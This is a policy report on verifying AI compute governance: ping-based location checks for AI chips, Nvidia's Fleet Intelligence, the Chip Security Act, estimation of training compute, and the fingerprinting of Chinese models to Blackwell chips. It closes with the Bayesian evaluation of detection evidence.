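How much a reply rules out depends on geography. The nearest Chinese province to Singapore is Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a Singapore server in 5 milliseconds is clearly not in China. But Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, which leaves little time for delays. In such places, enforcers would need servers very close to the data centres.

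*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that timing a chip's replies to a server is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and still precise enough for export controls. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which advocates legislation, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). To prove a chip is that close using only the speed of light, a server would need a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. The claim therefore probably assumes either a dense network of servers or statistical estimates of normal network delay, which are weaker evidence than a physical limit.

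A fast reply proves that the chip, or at least its key, is near the server, but a slow reply only sets a maximum distance. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur takes 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, including Kuala Lumpur and parts of southern China. The delay might be due to diversion, a congested network or an indirect cable route.

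A missing reply is similarly ambiguous, since the chip may be switched off, broken or disconnected from the internet. An operator can delay or block a reply but cannot make a distant chip respond sooner, so this interference can create uncertainty but not false proof that the chip is nearby. If a chip has replied in 4 milliseconds for months and then stops replying, investigators have a reason to ask questions. They can notice the change only if they know which chips should be replying, which is one reason IAPS suggests combining the method with a central chip registry.

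### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET compared ping-based verification with the alternatives in the assessment that Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner in October 2026. It examined five classes of method. Inspectors can visit the chips, ask the owner to mail them in, or examine them by video. Companies can track their hardware with inventory software. The fifth class, geolocation, includes GPS, pings, and methods that estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

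CSET judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Feldgoise recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. Based on a large simulation, he considers pings more cost-effective than physical inspections. He sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicions.

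Location checks are difficult to secure against deception. An inspector can direct an employee with a camera around a data centre, but as Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the owner can stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed. GPS receivers have a similar weakness because the satellite signals they rely on can be imitated.

Physical visits are safer, but smugglers can still deceive inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites a 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. An inspector who only compares serial numbers with a list could therefore record chips as present after they had left. Inspectors could reduce this risk by arriving at short notice or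 by checking the chips' identities electronically.

Avellar recommends pinging large numbers of chips as a first check, then following up any anomaly with a video or on-site inspection. This order makes sense because pings can be repeated often with little effort, while inspectors on site can find out whether a chip that doesn't respond is broken, unplugged or missing.

### Idle chips, stolen keys and fingerprints

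Pings work only on chips that are running and connected. Avellar notes that they reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because a smuggler can divert a chip at any of the sales before it reaches a data centre. Pings would still show that the chip had never started responding from its approved location, but by then it could have been in China for weeks.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key it uses to sign replies. Another device could then use the key to answer from the approved location while the real chip was elsewhere, so a fast, valid reply would no longer show that the chip was nearby. Smugglers have physical access to the chips they divert, though extracting keys may be too difficult or expensive to repeat thousands of times.

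Tee and Happel propose to identify each chip by its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences between GPUs, which are harder to copy than a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised previously measured chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. This is promising, but enforcement would involve millions of chips, so even a very low error rate would produce many mistaken matches.

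A different kind of fingerprint can show which type of chip trained a model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using...* describes a method developed by the research group UnemploymentLabs. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers and divides this work among the chip's processing units. The division leaves a statistical pattern in the finished model that depends on the number of units, which is 132 in Nvidia's Hopper chips and 148 or 152 in its Blackwell chips. The researchers repeated the process on the same types of chip and matched the pattern in several Chinese models. When they changed the number of units, the match disappeared.

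The method needs the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it works only where a developer has published them. It also cannot show where the chips were, so it does not distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began to require a form of location verification before any law obliged it to. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia will also continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

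The customer installs a program on its servers that collects data without changing how the chips work and sends it to an Nvidia service. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, lists power use, temperature, hardware condition, configuration and network delay among the measurements. The software signs these measurements with a digital certificate built into each GPU. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quotes an Nvidia official's earlier explanation that the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers gives the approximate location.

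The identity check may be weaker on older chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but cryptographically verifies a component's authenticity only on the two newer generations. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips, which include the H100, made up about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled to China in 2024.

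Fleet Intelligence started as a voluntary management tool. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted it would do much to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. The new requirement removes that choice for neoclouds, at least on paper. It does not reach shell companies that never tell Nvidia they have chips, and a smuggler would have no reason to install the software on a server in China. The software is therefore mainly useful for checking whether a declared customer still has the chips it bought.

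Coverage remains low. Even if all 100,000 monitored GPUs were Nvidia B200s, each equivalent to between two and three H100s, they would make up little more than 1 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a starting date for the requirement or said exactly how it will check locations during government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalty for refusing. Before the wider requirement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether Nvidia's location checks meet CSET's criteria for ping-based verification or are closer to the inventory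 tools that did not meet them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location checking for advanced chips that leave the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). The Senate then included a companion version in its annual defence bill (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, 2026).

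In early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that the text had changed little during the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the package before the Act could become law, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

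The House committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as alternatives to ping-based signals. ZDNet Korea adds that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness. Chip companies would also have to report credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor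 smuggling*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him otherwise. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The CAIS Action Fund points out that Nvidia has publicly called software-based verification technically feasible to develop, and that working prototypes exist for H100s. Since Nvidia now requires its own customers to use such software, it is difficult to argue that tracking cannot be built. But neither Foster's account nor the prototypes show whether it would work reliably on millions of chips, including those whose owners want to defeat it.

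*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that location features would expose chips to manipulation and attack, and that operators could disable pings or send them through other networks. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could act as backdoors. Nvidia denies that they could.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that ping software would need no new hardware, could not read a customer's data and could not switch a chip off. It also quotes a clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring a kill switch. These points answer the fear of a deliberate backdoor well, but the software could still have ordinary flaws, which outsiders could look for if the code is public. Hoefer's point about other networks is weaker against a timing method, because a detour slows the reply. His point about disabling pings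 is stronger, though the missing replies would be noticed.

Hoefer also expects lawful companies to bear most of the burden, including dealing with false positives, while smugglers evade the system. Some of this burden is unavoidable if slow or missing replies lead to investigations. He is also right that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it, as with the rented chips in Malaysia.

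According to the CAIS Action Fund, the bill allows on-site audits or certification instead for data centres with no outside network connection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that owners could prepare for these audits, because the bill calls for them to be "periodic" but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the copied serial numbers in Allen's testimony support the concern. The Commerce Department could still require unannounced visits when it writes the rules, and it could act well before the one-year deadline.

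The duty would apply when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would do little to locate the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China.

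## Establishing what a known cluster was used for

A location check cannot show whether a chip is training a model, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. Baker and colleagues give an inspector two tasks: to check that the operator described its declared jobs accurately, and to check that those jobs account for all the work the cluster did. The second check is needed because an operator could describe some jobs accurately and leave out others.

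### Customer and billing records

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer without seeing its code, because it has to know which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count it as an advantage of regulating compute that a provider could potentially verify a customer's usage without access to proprietary information. A developer that rents 4,000 connected chips around the clock for two months may well be training a large model. It could also be serving users, though their demand normally rises and falls over the day.

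Billing data help an authority only if the provider knows who the customer is. Customer-identification rules, like those for banks, require a provider to check this before renting out chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models with potential for use in cyberattacks. The US remote access rule of 2026 gives providers another reason to check, since it depends on where a customer or its parent company is based.

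A developer could hide its identity behind a shell company or split its work among several providers. If it rents 1,000 H100s from each of four companies for three months, each company supplies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. The total is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only an authority that receives all four companies' records and connects the accounts would notice. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, has no outside provider to keep such records.

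### Notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act relies first on developers to report themselves. Once a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or its developer knows it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. Developers usually know early, because they must plan a large run and reserve chips for it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, the first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Erben and colleagues also want the EU to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold.

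If a developer stays silent, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It does not need to prove how many FLOP the training took, which helps when the training is poorly documented, because the Act's criteria also include the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. But to show that the developer broke its duty to notify under the compute threshold, the Commission would still need evidence about the compute. It would also have much less evidence about a model that the developer had never released.

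### Estimating training compute

Erben and colleagues describe a hardware-based estimate and a parameter-based one. The hardware-based estimate is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves on average. Suppose a cloud provider's records show that a developer rented 4,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so together they could have done at most 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation they would have done 8.3 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU threshold.

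The records do not show the utilisation, though. Meta reported between 38 and 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model, but another developer's software might be more or less efficient. The developer may also have spent some of the rented time on experiments and restarts that did not contribute to the final model. An H100 is also about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which some developers now use for much of their training. The table shows how much these unknowns change the estimate for the same 4,000 chips and 60 days.

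| Precision | Utilisation | Share of rented time spent on the final model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 75% | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16-bit | 30% | 100% | 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16-bit | 40% | 100% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 16-bit | 50% | 100% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 40% | 100% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 8-bit | 50% | 100% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest estimate is more than four times the lowest, and the threshold lies between them. An authority with only the bill could not tell whether the developer should have notified. It could be confident in clearer cases, such as a run of under two weeks, in which the same chips could not have reached 10²⁵ FLOP at 8-bit precision even at full speed.

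The parameter-based estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. The six stands for about two operations per weight to process a token and about four to work out how the weight should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would have needed about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these the calculation should count only the active parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token, so counting all of them would inflate the estimate more than twentyfold.

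Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates to verify a developer's declaration. This works best when the figures come from different sources, such as chip-hours from the cloud provider and tokens from the developer. The comparison can still miss a large lie. Suppose the developer in the example declared 15 trillion tokens but really used 25 trillion, which would take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The billed chip-hours would be consistent with 15 trillion tokens at 43 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, or with 25 trillion at 36 per cent and 8-bit precision. Both are plausible, so an inspector would also have to find out which precision the developer used.

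### Measuring a cluster while it runs

Power meters and other sensors can narrow these ranges because they measure the cluster directly. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors use the readings to estimate the cluster's total computation, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. A large remainder would suggest an undeclared job.

The same percentage error matters more as clusters grow. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the work of 10,000 H100s, the remaining 5 per cent would equal the work of 500 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, 500 chips would take about two months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest of the proposed international limits on training. In a cluster of 100,000, the same 5 per cent would reach it in six days. An operator could also understate how efficiently its declared jobs ran and use the spare capacity for something else. Baker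 and colleagues therefore list an open research problem: predicting the best utilisation a job could achieve and the power it would draw.

Network taps intercept the data passing between chips. Training a large model requires a lot of this traffic, and inspectors could compare it with what the declared job should produce. The taps sit outside the chips, so inspectors could add some versions to existing clusters and would not have to trust the chips' manufacturer. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. The traffic could reveal the developer's model and data, so both sides would have to vet the taps and analyse the recordings confidentially.

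On-chip attestation uses security features inside the chip. One of these, secure boot, prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. The chip could then keep a signed log of its activities for inspectors to analyse. Baker and colleagues expect this approach to eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and some of the features are already common. But a state might not trust chips that a rival's companies had designed, and some existing chips may be too insecure to rely on. Inspectors would also need a way to tell what a program does when its author has disguised it.

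### Saved snapshots and recomputation

The idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed that software built into each chip should occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights held in its memory. To avoid exposing the model, the record could be a hash, a short code that changes completely if the weights change. Developers would separately keep the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model from each training run.

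An inspector would later choose some chips at random and read their snapshots. The developer would have to match every snapshot to a declared run. The inspector would then take a saved version of the model, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and check whether the result matched the next saved version. If it did, the inspector would have good evidence that this part of the record was genuine, and could use the full record to check the amount of compute and the data against the rules.

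Random sampling reduces the number of chips an inspector has to check. If a secret run used one in twenty of a cluster's chips, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the cluster had 10,000 chips or 100,000. The inspector would need to sample about 3,000 chips for the same chance of catching a run that used one in a thousand. These figures assume that the chips took a snapshot during the secret run and that the operator could not alter it. Shavit's scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that keep no snapshots.

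Repeating the training can give slightly different weights even when the developer is honest, because chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The inspector has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide false steps within that tolerance. The developer could also design code and data so that a false record passes the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data among the main unsolved problems.

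In Baker and colleagues' scheme, inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a small separate cluster that both sides could physically secure, to check that the jobs were genuine. They would use the power measurements to check that the declared jobs accounted for the cluster's total work. Much of this equipment did not exist when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they expected states to be able to get around both the on-chip and the external devices until research had progressed substantially. They expected whistleblower programmes to be ready much sooner.

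Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, has since made progress on part of this problem by building FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. An inspector can check the proof without repeating the work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU capacity as generating the reply normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

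Proving every reply would be too expensive for an operator, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent to its computing costs. An inspector would have to choose which replies to check after the operator had committed to them. Otherwise, the operator could run the declared model only when it expected a check. Anthropic also warns that its published method, its formal proof and the working code may not match exactly. FlashProve covers only inference, the use of a finished model, and a valid proof would not show what the rest of the cluster was doing.

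### Reinforcement learning

Inference and training are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, just as answering a customer is, and it can use most of the computing power. Power readings from a cluster training a model this way might therefore show much the same pattern as those from a cluster serving the public.

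The result also depends on which computation the rule counts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a released model's weights, with specific exclusions. That definition should include the inference a model uses to generate attempts during training. If a developer spent 80 per cent of a run's computation on attempts and 20 per cent on adjusting the weights, a regulator that exempted inference would record only the 20 per cent.

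Snapshots of a model's weights could help distinguish serving customers from reinforcement learning. A model that serves the public keeps the same weights until its developer releases a new version, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly sends updated weights to the chips that generate the model's attempts at a task. An inspector who found the weights changing every hour would have reason to doubt that the cluster was only serving customers. But the developer could keep the weights fixed, save a large batch of the model's answers and train another model on them elsewhere. Nothing on the first cluster would look like training, so an inspector would have to find out where the answers went to connect the cluster to the training.

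### Evidence in the finished model

A finished model can also provide evidence, as in the fingerprinting of Chinese models mentioned earlier. In *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs, November 2026), former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips.

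Before training, a model is filled with random numbers from a generator that always gives the same sequence for the same starting number, or seed. The number of parallel workers on the chip determines where each number goes. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff relays DePue's simplified example, in which one worker out of 48 fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

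Training overwrites most of these numbers, but a few survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce the surviving numbers. Such a large search will produce some matches by chance, so he tested the results on weights he had left out of the search. He calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations from random. The best results for the six models were between 49 and 1,385.

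He also repeated the process on real chips. DeepSeek had used the same seed for its older V3 model and for V4-Flash, so the comparison isolated the effect of the hardware. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values he tested in V3. A Blackwell B300 could not reproduce them. For V4-Flash, the B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights, while the H100 reproduced none. Another 16 rows were very similar, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200, another Blackwell product, reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

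DePue identified one alternative to Blackwell, AMD's MI300X, which can produce the same layout if its user switches off at least half of its computing units. However, Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values in V4-Flash where the two would give different results, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. DePue could not make this distinction for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to set up every chip in the cluster in the same odd way. The six models are not all independent cases, since Moonshot developed Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3.

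DePue ran a broader test of the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* quotes his report as saying that the results matched the disclosures in every case. This is good evidence that the method works, though 24 successes are still compatible with an error rate of about one in ten. More tests of this kind may be hard to arrange. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded ones in *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* and found that few developers report the hardware they used for training.

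Independent replication is incomplete. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a 14 November analysis which found that the public code had data for only five sets of weights, with none for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. At that point, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The V4-Flash result is still strong, because 445 exact rows are extremely unlikely to occur by chance and anyone with a B300 and the right files should be able to check them.

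The match shows which type of chip created the starting weights, but the developer could then have moved the model to other hardware for training. DePue thinks Blackwell chips were probably also used for training, but he does not claim to have proved it. He also estimated how many each run would have needed. For V4-Flash, his main estimate is 1,000 to 1,500 chips for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the report gives these numbers with little confidence. They are too uncertain to establish whether a run crossed a compute threshold.

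The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. A US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to NDTV Profit's *The Mystery Of 445 Rows*. In July a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand. DePue's results are consistent with both smuggled and rented chips, so they cannot establish that anyone broke the law.

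Hopper patterns are even less useful to an enforcer. The H100, H800 and H200 all leave the same pattern, and the United States now allows Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. So a Chinese model with a Hopper pattern could come from smuggled or legal chips.

The method will probably also become less useful now that developers know about it. They could create the starting weights on an ordinary processor or a permitted chip, overwrite the unused rows before publication, or keep the weights private. DePue found no recognisable pattern in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash, though this does not show DeepSeek deliberately removed one.

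## How much a detection proves

How much a detection proves depends on how well the method works and how common breaches are among the sites, chips or users it examines. If breaches are rare, a method that classifies nearly every site correctly can still be wrong about most of the sites it flags.

The base rate is the share of the sites, chips or users examined that are in breach. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant ones that the detection method flags. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is if there is a breach than if there is none.

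### An invented search of 1,000 sites

In a hypothetical example, an authority has a list of 1,000 sites that could house a large cluster, and two of them contain a hidden one, so the base rate is 0.2 per cent. Its screening method flags 90 per cent of sites with a hidden cluster and 5 per cent of sites without one. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two sites with hidden clusters and 49.9 of the other 998, or 51.7 in total. The chance that a flagged site has a hidden cluster is 1.8 divided by 51.7, which is only 3.5 per cent.

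The method gives the right answer for 95 per cent of sites, yet more than 96 per cent of its detections are false. People often confuse these two numbers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, gives an example in which a flagged essay has only about a 16 per cent chance of being AI-written. It adds that nobody can read a detector's score as a probability without knowing how common AI text was assumed to be when the detector was calibrated.

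Screening is still useful, since it has cut the authority's list from 1,000 sites to 52. Its likelihood ratio is 18 (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent). To combine this with other evidence, it is easiest to work with odds, the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that any site is guilty start at 2 to 998, and a positive screening multiplies them by 18. If the authority then receives an independent second signal with a likelihood ratio of 10, such as an informant's report, the probability of guilt rises from 3.5 to 26.5 per cent. If inspectors then visit and report a hidden cluster, and their report has a likelihood ratio of 18, the probability rises to about 87 per cent, which means that about 13 per cent of sites with all this evidence against them would still be innocent.

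A clean inspection is also evidence. If inspectors find 90 per cent of hidden clusters and wrongly report one at 5 per cent of innocent sites, a clean inspection lowers the probability of a hidden cluster from 26.5 per cent to 3.7 per cent, about what it was after screening.

Requiring several positive results also means that more hidden clusters go undetected. If the second signal appeared at 80 per cent of hidden clusters, only 65 per cent of all hidden clusters would test positive at all three stages.

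### Signals that share a cause

The multiplication works only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from another more likely. Suppose the informant's report reaches the authority through two intelligence agencies, and an analyst counts it twice. The calculated probability rises to 78 per cent, although the evidence supports only 26.5 per cent. If the informant is lying or mistaken, both agencies are wrong. The analyst needs to know how each agency learned of the site, but the agencies may be reluctant to say.

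Koopmanschap and Barten expect combining independent methods to raise the chance of finding a cluster, but heat and electricity use are not fully independent signals. A cryptocurrency mine would trigger both, because it also contains many computers that run almost constantly.

Suppose screening had looked for heat, and the authority then checked the flagged sites' electricity records. Heavy, steady demand might be rare among the 998 innocent sites but common among the 50 that screening had wrongly flagged. If 60 per cent of those 50 showed such demand, compared with 90 per cent of hidden clusters, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. The probability of guilt would rise from 3.5 to 5.1 per cent. A record of AI chip purchases would probably help more, since a cryptocurrency mine has little reason to buy AI chips.

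### When the base rate is a guess

In the example, the authority's analysts know that two in 1,000 sites contain a hidden cluster. In practice they would have to guess, and the answer depends heavily on that guess. The table repeats the calculation with a tenth as many hidden clusters and with ten times as many.

| Hidden clusters per 1,000 sites | After screening | After the second signal | After a positive inspection |
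|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 39% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 26.5% | 87% |
| 20 | 27% | 79% | 98.5% |

Two analysts who agreed on all the evidence could therefore disagree about whether the site was probably in violation. This is a good reason to report the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers who assume different base rates can draw their own conclusions.

Even the number of candidate sites is uncertain. The earlier range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts is only a 70 per cent interval, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If two hidden clusters were among 20,000 candidates, the same screening would wrongly flag about 1,000 sites, and each flagged site would have a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a hidden cluster.

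The number of breaches is even harder to estimate because, as with smuggled chips, nobody knows what share goes undetected. Random inspections could help, but mainly by ruling out a high rate of breaches. If the authority inspected 100 of the 1,000 sites at random, it would miss both hidden clusters about four times in five. Finding nothing would make 20 or 30 hidden clusters unlikely, but would barely distinguish two from none.

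The likelihood ratio may also be a guess. It would be for Clymer's satellite classifier, because its false alarm rate is unknown. If screening wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent sites instead of 5, a flagged site in the example would have a 15 per cent chance of being guilty. Any test on ordinary data centres would also overstate how well a method finds clusters that someone is trying to hide.

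### A chip that stops answering pings

When a chip stops answering location checks, diversion is one of several possible explanations. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, an honest owner of 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, or one every six weeks. A single silent chip in a cluster of that size is therefore very weak evidence of smuggling.

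If 200 chips stopped reporting on the same night, separate hardware failures would be extremely unlikely to be the cause. But one power cut or damaged cable could stop all 200 from reporting, so they would not count as 200 independent pieces of evidence. The table lists patterns and records that could help investigators distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Likely pattern | Further data |
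|---|---|---|
| Broken chip | One chip is silent while others in its server still answer | Repair records, the failed chip, its replacement's serial number |
| Power cut or maintenance | Whole racks go silent together and later return | Electricity readings, maintenance schedule |
| Network fault or new firewall | Every chip at the site is silent, but power use is normal | The network provider's outage log, a test over another connection |
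| Lawful move or storage | Silence begins around a recorded shipment | Transport and warehouse records, replies from the new site |
| Deliberate disconnection from the internet | The whole site stays silent and the owner gave notice | On-site audit |
| Diversion | Chips stay silent and the owner cannot produce them | Request to return chosen chips, unannounced visit |

The request to return chips would work as a test because it is hard to meet when the chips are in the wrong country. Avellar suggests choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner who missed the deadline would face further investigation, not an automatic finding of guilt. This is sensible because an honest owner might also miss the deadline if the courier was late.

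A passed inspection can mislead too. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the real servers to China, then filled a facility with non-working copies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes another case in which a defendant allegedly helped to organise sham inspections.

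If smugglers can often pass a visual inspection, passing one is weak evidence in an owner's favour. Avellar therefore recommends that inspectors also test whether the equipment works. Pings have a similar weakness, since someone who took control of a trusted server could falsify its timings.

### The Vela flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979, the US satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere characteristically produce such a flash, and the United States had built the Vela satellites to look for them. Intel Today's *On This Day — The VELA Incident (September 22 1979)* (2020), quoting Wikipedia, reports that all 41 double flashes the satellites had previously detected came from nuclear explosions.

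Even with a perfect record of that length, about 7 per cent of such signals could be false. The satellite was also ten years old, more than two years past its design life (Burr and Cohen 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). The White House science office already knew that the ageing Vela satellites were producing false signals, so the satellites' earlier record may have been a poor guide to this one.

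Experts initially leaned towards a nuclear test as the explanation for the signal. The physicist Richard Garwin wrote in October that he would bet 2 to 1 on a test. He then joined a White House panel under Jack Ruina of MIT and signed its conclusion that the signal was probably not nuclear. Exactly why he changed his mind is still unknown.

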